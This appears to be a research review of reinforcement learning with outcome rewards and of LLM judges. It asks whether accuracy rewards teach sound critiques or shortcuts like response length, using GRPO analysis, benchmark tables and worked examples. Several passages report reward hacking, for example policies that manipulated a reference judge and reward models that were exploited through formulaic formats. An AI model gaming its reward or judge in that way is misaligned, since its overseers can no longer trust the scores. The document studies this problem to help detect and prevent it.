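One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a variant of GRPO that rewarded right answers. It used CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning in each solution three times. In one 2024 problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still got the right answer, 480. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the trained model scored higher than the base model at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it came out after the base model's training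 data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was no benefit on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of right answers to the training questions that had correct reasoning began to rise almost at once. After 180 steps, the model was answering nearly all the easier questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its reasoning was still flawed. GRPO cannot correct this flawed reasoning once every answer in a group is right.

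These results depend on a language model's ability to recognise bad reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the measure by inserting errors separately into the reasoning and the final answers of solutions, and found that the checking model's approval depended heavily on the final answer. The checker may therefore pass flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer, which the measure is supposed to catch. This makes the absolute scores doubtful, but it is less of a problem for the comparison on AIME, where the checker did reject the reasoning behind many of the base model's right answers.

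Reasoning can improve as the theorem predicts, but only by a small amount. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes GRPO training on logic problems with a reward for the answer and its format. On the hard problems, right answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, while the share of solutions that a GPT model rated as sound rose from 9.0% to 21.97%. Although the share of sound solutions more than doubled, at least three quarters of the right answers after training still came with flawed reasoning.

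Small models may barely reason. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model trained on number puzzles wrote only that the player needed to solve the puzzle, and then gave its answer. Switching to a variant of GRPO made little difference.

### A good strategy that does not carry over

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, give a finer account of how a reward for the final answer can shape the steps before it. They consider the model's chance of eventually succeeding, $p(s_t)$, after it has written $t$ words. This chance ends at 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the changes along the way add up to the reward minus the starting chance:

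$$R - p(s_0) = \sum_t \big[p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)\big]$$

Pang and Wang show that the ideal training update credits each word with the change it brings. GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, but its average update over a large group points in the same direction as the ideal one. A step that rules out many wrong answers therefore gets more credit than a step that rules out one, even though nobody has labelled the steps.

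To see which strategies this favours, Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short programs that turn one string of digits into another and asked it to find two inputs that would produce a given output. The model could work backwards through the program, which they call derivation, or try whole strings one after another, which they call enumeration. They trained it on 18 functions with a reward that depended only on its solutions, and used another language model to classify its reasoning.

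The model was about 90% accurate on six new functions of the same kind and used derivation in 85% of cases. Pang and Wang then tested it on four harder sets of tasks. Accuracy stayed above 80% on the set that asked for three to six solutions instead of two. The model used derivation less than half the time on the other three sets, which had longer outputs, longer outputs with more solutions, or functions that changed the length of the string. Its accuracy on the length-changing functions fell to 6%. When it failed, it usually kept trying strings until it ran out of space.

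The experiment partly supports the defence, because the reward taught the model an effective strategy without any supervision of its reasoning. But the model stopped using that strategy on unfamiliar problems, where it would have helped most. A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that the model often chose a strategy before analysing the function. A judge could similarly learn to check claims on pairs like those in its training set and fall back on length or tone elsewhere.

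Pang and Wang partly remedied this by changing the training problems. When half of them had a single solution, which gives derivation a clearer advantage, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets. Its accuracy there improved a great deal, and its accuracy on the familiar kind of problem didn't change. When three quarters of the problems had a single solution, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes in its derivations.

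Their account of credit also applies to shortcuts. In the set of 1,000 pairs, a few words noting which response is longer raise a judge's chance of matching the label from 50% to 80%. A careful critique takes several paragraphs to produce the same increase.

### The record of judges trained for accuracy

Judges trained mainly on accuracy rewards have done well, including on tests designed to mislead them with style. The clearest comparison comes from the work on J1, in which Whitehouse and colleagues trained two Llama models with GRPO. They also tested versions of the same models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but had not been trained as judges. In the table, PPE Correctness contains pairs in which one response is verifiably right, and PPE Preference contains choices made by users of a public chatbot site. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts only if it is right whichever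 response comes first. All figures are percentages.

| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B, original** | 54.0 | 32.3 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| **8B, imitating R1** | 69.3 | 30.5 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| **8B, J1** | 73.4 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| **70B, original** | 69.5 | 48.6 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| **70B, imitating R1** | 80.8 | 46.0 | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| **70B, J1** | 82.7 | 60.0 | 72.9 | 66.3 |

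The smaller judge gained 19 points on RM-Bench and the larger one gained 13. These gains would be surprising if the judges had mainly learned to reward style, since RM-Bench includes many pairs in which the worse response looks better. Imitating R1 produced most of the same gain, so much of it may come from reasoning at length, which the accuracy reward evidently encouraged without examples to copy. The larger judge also improved by 7.2 points at finding the correct response but by only 0.4 at predicting what people preferred, whereas a judge that had learned what people like would have improved more at predicting preferences.

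On JudgeBench, the smaller judge's accuracy averaged over the two response orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%, so most of its gain came from changing its verdict less often when the responses were swapped. Even the larger judge still changed about 20% of its verdicts after a swap.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Their best judge scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, against 70.9% for the best scalar reward model they listed. The accuracy-only Qwen judges described earlier scored about the same as RM-R1. The best RM-R1 judge, however, started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and other versions first imitated critiques by stronger models. To separate these influences, Chen and colleagues experimented with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 85.8% at the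 start, 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and 91.4% with the full method, which added better instructions and critiques to imitate. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient.

One of their examples, in which a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, shows what may have been missing. The judge that had no critiques to imitate in training praised the first response as comprehensive and well organised. The judge trained to imitate critiques gave accuracy the most weight, noticed that some of the symptoms in that response were not typical of the disease, and chose the other response. This is only one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

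Another comparison isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning. For *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), the researchers trained judges to reason before their verdicts, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. They trained a second set, called DirectJudge, on the same data to give verdicts immediately. Results on RewardBench, in percent, were as follows:

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
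|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, immediate verdict** | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| **7B, reasoning first** | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| **32B, immediate verdict** | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| **32B, reasoning first** | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Almost all of the benefit was on mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the right answer and compare. On conversation and safety, the reasoning judges were sometimes worse. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern if $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$ for problems with checkable answers and much closer to $\beta$ for the rest. The reasoning judges were also good at picking one answer out of 32. On MATH problems, the larger one picked a correct answer 89.8% of the time, against 56.3% for a scalar reward model.

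*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the largest gain, 23 points, on held-out pairs of stories like those in the training set. A judge could also improve on such pairs by learning a shortcut.

### When these judges train another model

A judge that had learned only shortcuts should be a poor source of reward for a policy. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports using its larger judge to train a seven-billion-parameter model on questions with no answers supplied. The model's scores rose steadily on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of difficult factual and scientific questions. This is good evidence that the judge had learned more than shortcuts, because both tests have answer keys and a policy cannot raise its score with a confident tone.

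They also used the judge to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B by DPO. This raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. The confidence intervals for 55.4 and 51.9 overlap, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to score responses, so a policy can raise its score by producing responses that such judges generally favour.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared reasoning judges with ordinary ones. Policies trained against the ordinary judges followed the familiar pattern, in which the judge's scores keep rising while those from a stronger reference judge begin to fall. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored well with the reference judge, but by producing responses that manipulated it.

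*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports the results least favourable to this case. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reasoning judges trained with GRPO were more accurate than judges trained to imitate the labels, which answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak. More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse source of reward. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

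The 32-billion-parameter judge that compared the policies also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the immediate judge's policy in only 42. High scores could also hide a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the immediate judge began with the same line. Since both kinds of judge learned only from which story won, the comparison gives little evidence about whether rewarding the critique as well would have helped. It does show that gains in accuracy on held-out pairs need not make a judge more useful for training.

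### What the labels must provide

The theorem applies to one question at a time. In mathematics the answer key is nearly always right, so we can expect $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$ on almost every question. The pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues constructed are close to this case. Ordinary preference labels are less reliable. If annotators picked the worse of two responses because it was longer, a sound critique of that pair will usually get no reward and a comparison of lengths will get the full reward, so $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$ and GRPO favours the shortcut.

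The defence therefore holds only if sound assessment matches the preference labels more often than judging by length does. In the set of 1,000 pairs, the two match the labels equally often, so the accuracy reward favours neither.

A favourable average is also not enough for this argument, because $\beta$ averages over all flawed reasoning. Suppose that half of a judge's critiques are sound and match the label 80% of the time, 40% are guesses that match it 50% of the time, and the remaining 10% follow a shortcut that matches it 85% of the time. Then $\alpha$ is 0.80 and $\beta$ is only 0.57, so the theorem's condition holds comfortably. The average advantage is +0.25 for the sound critiques, −0.40 for the guesses and +0.36 for the shortcut. Training would reduce the guessing first and reinforce each use of the shortcut more strongly than each sound critique.

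## When a shortcut earns more accuracy than sound assessment

How strongly an accuracy reward favours sound critiques depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the rates at which sound critiques and other critiques reach the labelled verdict. If 30% of the critiques that a judge samples are sound, the formulas of Wen and colleagues give these average advantages under GRPO:

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Sound critiques | Other critiques |
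|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | 0.95 | 0.05 | +1.35 | −0.58 |
| **Judge that otherwise guesses** | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.43 | −0.18 |
| **Judge that otherwise uses an equally accurate shortcut** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Judge that otherwise uses a slightly better shortcut** | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Training still favours sound critiques when the alternative is guessing, but only about a third as strongly as in mathematics. In the last row, training replaces them with the shortcut. The average of −0.04 is small compared with the variation between single critiques, so it takes about 800 sound critiques to exceed one standard error. But a judge that writes eight critiques per pair produces that many sound ones in about 330 pairs, and preference datasets often hold tens of thousands of pairs. A shortcut that is only two percentage points more accurate can therefore displace sound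 assessment.

### The reward on a single pair

These rates are averages over many pairs, whereas GRPO compares critiques of one pair at a time. Wen and colleagues state their theorem for any prompt, which requires $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$ on every prompt. This cannot hold for preference pairs if the other critiques compare lengths. Each pair has a fixed label, which the longer response either matches or doesn't, so a critique based on length earns the reward every time on some pairs and never on others.

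Take the set of 1,000 pairs again, and a judge whose critiques are either perfect assessments (30%) or comparisons of length (70%):

| | Pairs | Advantage of sound critiques | Advantage of length critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both match the label** | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only assessment matches** | 160 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| **Only length matches** | 160 | −1.53 | +0.65 |
| **Neither matches** | 40 | 0 | 0 |

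On 680 pairs, every critique gets the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from them. On 640 of these, the label is correct and length happens to agree with it, so a judge that compares lengths isn't penalised. Training penalises the shortcut on only 160 pairs, and it penalises sound assessment just as heavily on another 160.

Conflict pairs alone therefore decide which method earns more. If they make up a share $c$ of the data, and the label sides with length on a share $\ell$ of them, then

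$$\alpha - \beta = c\,(1 - 2\ell)$$

The shortcut is more accurate than sound assessment whenever $\ell$ is above one half. The shortcut's accuracy over the whole dataset does not determine this on its own. Length could match 90% of the labels and still be less accurate than an assessment that matches 95%, or match 55% and be more accurate than one that matches 53%.

Real judges also make mistakes when they assess. Suppose a judge's sound critiques reach the labelled verdict 80% of the time on every pair. Where length matches the label, critiques that rely on length always reach that verdict, so a sound critique that misses it is one of the few failures in its group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly every verdict matches the label, so that failure gets a large negative advantage. Sound critiques have an average advantage of −0.59 on these pairs and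 +1.31 on pairs where length contradicts the label.

In very large groups, those two effects balance when length matches only 69% of the labels. Above that, training favours length over an assessment that is right 80% of the time. In groups of eight, the balance point is about 77%, because many groups contain only right verdicts and so provide no training signal. Without the division by the standard deviation, the balance point would be 80%. The model is crude, since real critiques fail more often on hard pairs. Still, it gives some support to the view that the learning algorithm is at fault, because GRPO's way of scaling rewards can favour a shortcut that is less accurate than assessment.

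Scalar reward models also treat the two kinds of pair differently. Those that Verhoeven and colleagues trained for their July 2026 study had to memorize the pairs that went against length. Response features and the datasets' records of people and models explained 52% of the variation in the reward models' performance on unseen PRISM pairs, and 38% on COMMUNITY. Length accounts for only part of that, since the records also include which model wrote each PRISM response.

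### How far the labels agree with anyone

Sound assessment cannot match unreliable labels very often. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, people chose the same response in 68.0% of the 75 comparisons. If each judgement matches a person's stable preference independently with probability $a$, two judgements agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Agreement of 68% implies $a$ is 0.80, so an $\alpha$ of 0.80 is realistic for labels from a single person.

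Agreement between different people can be lower still. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators comparing arguments for persuasiveness agreed 56.0% of the time, which would make $a$ 0.67 by the same formula. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, asked three annotators to choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and exactly two agreed on 52.54%, so two annotators picked at random agreed about 57% of the time. The paper calls this highly consistent, and it is well above the 25% expected from random choices, but one annotator's label is still a weak guide to another's.

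Collecting more labels per pair helps if the annotators' errors are independent. With three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if the annotators share a taste, taking the majority vote strengthens its effect on the labels.

The legal comparisons that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 show how this could happen. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the stronger document 66.9% of the time. A follow-up reversed the lengths so that the weaker document in every pair was the longer one, and the lawyers then chose the longer document 56.3% of the time. If those choices were training labels, always picking the longer document would be 12.6 points more accurate than always picking the stronger one. If every lawyer had the same 56.3% chance of choosing the longer document on every pair, a majority of three would choose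 it 59% of the time. Some choices of the longer document may still have been sound, if the extra words were useful.

*Preferred, Not Safer*, from August 2026, reports a conflict between medical preferences and safety for both short and long case descriptions. A judge that put safety first would lose accuracy on labels based on those preferences. The preferred responses may have been better in other ways, but a developer can't expect those labels to produce a judge of clinical safety.

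The HelpSteer3 results of Zongqi Wang and colleagues give a more favourable estimate. Good critiques almost never led to wrong verdicts, which puts $\alpha$ close to 1. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small RM-R1 judge were each right on 75% of pairs, their rates of flawed critiques would imply a $\beta$ of about 0.44 for Gemini and 0.57 for RM-R1. Flawed critiques would then do little better than guessing, and the accuracy reward would strongly favour good critiques.

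But this estimate is partly circular, because critiques were graded against the annotators' own reasons. When the annotators preferred the worse response, a sound critique would disagree with them and be graded as flawed. Most of the sound critiques that contradict the labels are therefore not counted as sound, which makes $\alpha$ look higher than it is. A fairer estimate would need graders who did not know which response the annotators had chosen.

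### How well length predicts the label

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested the length rule on HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two chatbot replies. Picking the longer reply matched 52.9% of the test-set labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran the same test on RewardBench and JudgeBench, excluding pairs whose responses differed in length by less than about 15%. The table also includes the legal comparisons and the pairs from the delta learning paper discussed earlier.

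| | Date of figure | Longer response matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF, 8,552 test pairs** | November 2026 | 52.9% |
| **HH-RLHF, 8,000 other pairs** | November 2026 | 51.8% |
| **RewardBench, 1,135 pairs** | September 2026 | 49.9% |
| **JudgeBench, 181 pairs** | September 2026 | 49.7% |
| **Responses from many models** | 2026 | 55% |
| **Responses from two Qwen models** | 2026 | 82% |
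| **Legal documents, original lengths** | May 2026 | about 67% |
| **Legal documents, lengths reversed** | May 2026 | 56.3% |

Length predicts the label poorly on most of these sets. The 80% in the 1,000-pair example is realistic only for the pairs from two Qwen models, because researchers built that data in a way that made length correlate with the label. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (April 2026) similarly found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average and that length alone could not separate them from rejected ones.

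On the benchmarks, sound assessment is much more accurate than a shortcut. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-6 was right on 90.7% of RewardBench pairs when the rejected response was less than half as long as the preferred one, and on 91.7% when it was at least twice as long. But most pairs in these test sets have a clearly better response, and training labels are often less clear. On HH-RLHF, Kirin's classifiers used a language model's internal states and still matched only 61.5% to 65.6% of the labels. That was about ten points better than the length rule, though Kirin notes that the classifiers may use length less directly.

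Length can also work much better on some prompts than an overall figure indicates. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026) estimates the effect of length on users' votes while holding other measured properties of the responses constant. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, and 66% on prompts that rank one standard deviation higher on one of the paper's prompt scores. A model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark index than an otherwise identical one wins 53% of the time, not counting any gain from greater accuracy or better style. A standard deviation of length and ten index points are not equivalent units, but the results show that length can have a sizeable effect on votes even after the analysis accounts for accuracy.

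A judge can also combine several weak cues. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an October analysis of votes on the French site compar:IA, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, and estimates the effects of length, formatting and language together. A researcher has to separate these cues to explain the votes, but a judge can earn reward from all of them at once. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of features people can understand carried most of the signal in seven preference datasets. Some of those features may be real qualities, so the finding doesn't show that shortcuts predict most of the labels, but it does mean that accuracy from length alone understates what a judge could earn from shortcuts.

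Some cues predict the label only on one kind of prompt. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose simple patterns and turn them into code, then kept those that predicted the label in two separate parts of the data. In the safety section of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, where 1 would mean no association, and every pair with that pattern had the same label. In the section on precise instruction following, none of 95 patterns passed this test.

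A refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so the safety pattern may reflect good judgement on those pairs. It becomes a shortcut if the judge also favours apologetic refusals of harmless requests. But on the safety pairs, a judge that only checks for an apology gets the same reward as one that assesses the danger.

### What a judge can do without the prompt

A judge that is not given the prompt cannot check whether a response answers it, so its accuracy would show how much reward is available without a full assessment. The direct test is to train a judge on the responses alone, but Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a less direct one in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*.

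Training can allow a reward model to ignore prompts. A dataset typically contains each pair of responses under only one prompt, so widening the preferred response's score margin over the other lowers the Bradley-Terry loss whether or not the model uses the prompt. Researchers tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two of the datasets it had trained on, replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred near their original values, so the model would often prefer the same response even if the user had asked something else.

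*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (February 2025) similarly found that, for solutions to reasoning problems, deleting the question generally changed a reward model's score less than deleting parts of the solution did.

*Poolwise* (October 2026) seems to contradict this. It gave reward models one response with several possible prompts, and some models scored the response highest with its own prompt 94% to 97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt outscored random ones only about 20% of the time, which is chance. So these models' scores do depend on whether a response fits the prompt.

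Both results can be true. The two responses in a preference pair usually address the same request, so fitting the prompt raises both scores, and the increase cancels when the judge compares them. The April paper *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It trained a model to recover the prompt's intent from the response. When used to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, that model had an accuracy near 50%, however much data it was trained on. If both responses fit the prompt about equally well, checking the fit adds almost nothing to a judge's accuracy.

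The prompt matters more when it decides which style is better. *RMGAP* (May 2026) takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt for each one that makes it the best of the four. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits one request, while a casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. A judge that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time and score 50% on pairwise comparisons. Two Skywork reward models scored 64.66% and 69.97%, so they used the prompt, but not very well.

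A reader can often spot a false claim or a contradiction from the response alone, so ignoring the prompt is not always a shortcut. The prompt-swapping results therefore show that reward models can skip one part of a sound assessment without losing much accuracy, but not that they rely on style.

### Conditions that favour a shortcut

**Noisy labels** help a shortcut most when the errors favour the cue it uses. Random errors only narrow the gap between the shortcut and sound assessment. If sound assessment identifies the better response 95% of the time and length does so 65% of the time, they match 77% and 59% of the labels after 20% are flipped at random. Errors that favour longer responses can make length the more accurate method, which supports the view that the data are to blame. A developer could measure this by having experts judge a random sample of conflict pairs without seeing the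 labels, then counting how often the original annotators had wrongly sided with length. This would not settle every pair, since in PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found a group of politically charged prompts on which people might reasonably prefer different responses.

A predictive cue also supports the data view, but how predictive it must be depends on the training objective. A scalar reward model can lower its loss by using any cue that adds information, even one less accurate than assessment. Under an accuracy reward, if the alternative is perfect assessment, the cue must match the labels more often than assessment does on pairs where the two disagree. The useful baseline is a classifier that sees only surface features, with its accuracy reported beside that of careful readers for each type of prompt. This baseline shows what a judge could exploit, but not whether it does. On a language-inference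 dataset, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 that neither of the two models they tested relied on.

When few pairs put length and quality in conflict, the reward has little influence on which method the judge learns, because the difference in accuracy cannot exceed those pairs' share of the data. In the original legal comparisons, the better document was the shorter one in only 0.7% of pairs. Even if the lawyers had chosen the better document in every one of those pairs, assessing quality would have been only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than following length. Because the data make the two methods almost equally accurate, the learning algorithm may favour whichever cue is more available. Researchers could test this by adding conflict pairs with carefully checked labels, a few at a time, and recording when the judge stops following length. If it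 keeps following length well after assessment has become more accurate, the learning algorithm is at least partly responsible.

**When a judge rarely produces sound critiques**, training has little to reinforce. If only 2% of its critiques are sound, a group of eight contains none about 85% of the time. The theorem still gives each sound critique a positive average advantage if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, but few are sampled. Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict would not help in groups with no sound critiques, so this condition supports neither the data view nor the view that the verdict-only reward is to blame. It suggests that the problem lies in the judge's starting abilities and in how the algorithm explores. Wen and colleagues say that a model often needs fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to bring its reasoning closer to the right form. Graders who have not seen the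 labels can test for this condition by measuring the share of sound critiques among many samples from the untrained judge.

**Long checks** can lose to a shortcut even though the accuracy reward doesn't penalize effort, because each added step is another chance for error. If a critique needs ten steps and each is right 98% of the time, all ten are right only 82% of the time. A shortcut that matches 85% of the labels could then earn more reward, even if every label were correct. Graders could test for this by sorting sound critiques by number of steps and comparing their accuracy with the shortcut's on the same pairs. If the longer critiques are less accurate than the shortcut, the accuracy reward favors dropping them. If they are more accurate and training still removes them, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause.

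## Why held-out accuracy cannot show which one a judge learned

Developers usually check a new judge on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training pairs but aren't used in training. The share of held-out labels the judge matches is its in-distribution accuracy. This check catches a judge that has only memorized its training pairs, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a cue that predicts the labels in the training pairs will usually predict them in the held-out pairs too.

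### How far two equally accurate judges can disagree

In the set of 1,000 pairs, a judge that assesses the responses and a judge that compares their lengths both match 800 labels, yet they give different verdicts on 320 pairs. When two judges disagree about a pair, exactly one of them contradicts the label, because only two verdicts are possible. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the pairs, then the share on which they disagree is

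$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

In the example this is 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.04, or 0.32. The judges disagree most when they are never wrong on the same pair, so two judges with 80% accuracy can disagree on up to 40% of pairs, and two with 95% accuracy on up to 10%.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved a version of this limit and gave an example that reaches it. In that example, four classifiers each get 75 of 100 points right, and any two disagree on 50. In real data on whether people would reoffend, they found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people.

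Sampling error makes it even harder to tell judges apart. For a judge with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 1,000 test pairs is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1000}$, or 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±2.5 points. The margin for the difference between two judges depends on how often they disagree. For two equally accurate judges that disagree on 32% of pairs, it is about ±3.5 points. Testing on 100,000 pairs would shrink that margin to ±0.35 points, but both judges would still score about 80%.

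### When length stops predicting the label

Suppose the developer now uses both judges on new pairs. The annotators still make mistakes on 20% of them, but the longer response wins only half the time. The judge that assesses the responses still scores 80%, while the judge that compares lengths falls to 50%.

The first score could not have predicted this, because it combines two different accuracies. Let $a_L$ be a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer response won, $a_S$ its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won, and $w$ the share of pairs that the longer response won. Then

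$$\text{accuracy} = w\,a_L + (1-w)\,a_S$$

The table adds a third judge, which leans toward shorter responses. All figures are percentages.

| | $a_L$ | $a_S$ | Accuracy when the longer response wins 80% | Accuracy when it wins 50% | Accuracy when it wins 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assesses the responses** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Compares lengths** | 100 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| **Leans toward shorter responses** | 75 | 100 | 80 | 87.5 | 95 |

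Held-out accuracy gives one equation with two unknowns. Adding test pairs from the same source leaves $w$ unchanged, so it measures the same combination of the unknowns more precisely but does not separate them.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if, with the same kind of model and the same data, it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which can have many solutions.

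They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model has to use the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they believe is cancerous, and a classifier that uses the ink will do better on the resulting photographs than one that uses only the lesion. We expect every model trained on such photographs to learn to use the ink. When training is underspecified, models trained the same way can instead have different faults because of something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

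Judges can have either problem, depending on the training objective. In the 1,000-pair example, length adds information about the label, so the Bradley-Terry loss rewards using it, which creates a structural conflict. The accuracy reward gives both judges the same score, so it leaves the choice between them underspecified.

In one case, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either a person identified by profession or someone else, and the wording showed which was right.

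They measured how much each model's answers changed with the pronoun's gender, and how closely those changes followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another, about as wide a range as earlier work found across different types of model. A model's correlation was almost unrelated to its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08). Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

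Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same problem in scalar reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The three-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs of chatbot replies, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been between nearly equal responses, but reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that picked them did. In the summarization experiments, agreement fell further once they trained a policy against one of the reward models.

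Comparing models trained from different seeds will not reveal a shortcut that they have all learned. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models into one score, policies exploited it less, but they still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats because all the reward models gave those formats higher scores.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that validation accuracy cannot identify the model that will do best on a different kind of data unless the developer makes further assumptions. They trained models to answer questions about images while forcing each to rely on different features. Three of the models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data, although they used different parts of the images.

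Models that are equally accurate on familiar data sometimes perform similarly on new data too. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing models on data from new sources. Excluding two datasets that are scored on small subgroups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on new sources and 2.0 on familiar ones. The training data came from several sources, which may have made some shortcuts less useful.

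### A comparison of 19 models

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many of the annotators' reasons they give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang and colleagues measured 19 leading models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs and their rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' specific reasons that a model also gave. The two scores generally rose together, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both from 2025, had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but had much lower consistency.

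In one pair, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered slogans with hashtags. Response B offered three options under a heading that said they were under 100 characters. The annotators preferred B and made four criticisms:

- Response A left out the name Tips.
- Its hashtags were unsuitable for advertisements.
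- It broke the 100-character limit. (Its first slogan has 95 characters without the hashtags and 119 with them.)
- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models also chose B. The reasons o3 listed matched three of the four criticisms, including the one about the broken limit, but none of o3-mini's reasons matched any. o3-mini cited B's emoji, its clear labels, and its statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters, but did not check whether they were. That last reason would also apply to a response that claimed to meet the limit but broke it.

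The example does not prove that o3-mini chose B because of the heading, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones it used. The annotators also took the limit to mean characters, although the user did not specify a unit. Still, the accuracy score counts both verdicts as correct, so it gives a developer no reason to investigate the difference.

### What no score on a fixed test set can show

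A more detailed score on the same test set can distinguish the two judges in the 1,000-pair example, because they behave differently on the conflict pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, considers a related question that no such score can answer, however detailed. A developer corrects a judge's preference for one cue, such as length, and wants to know whether the corrected judge will train a better policy than the original.

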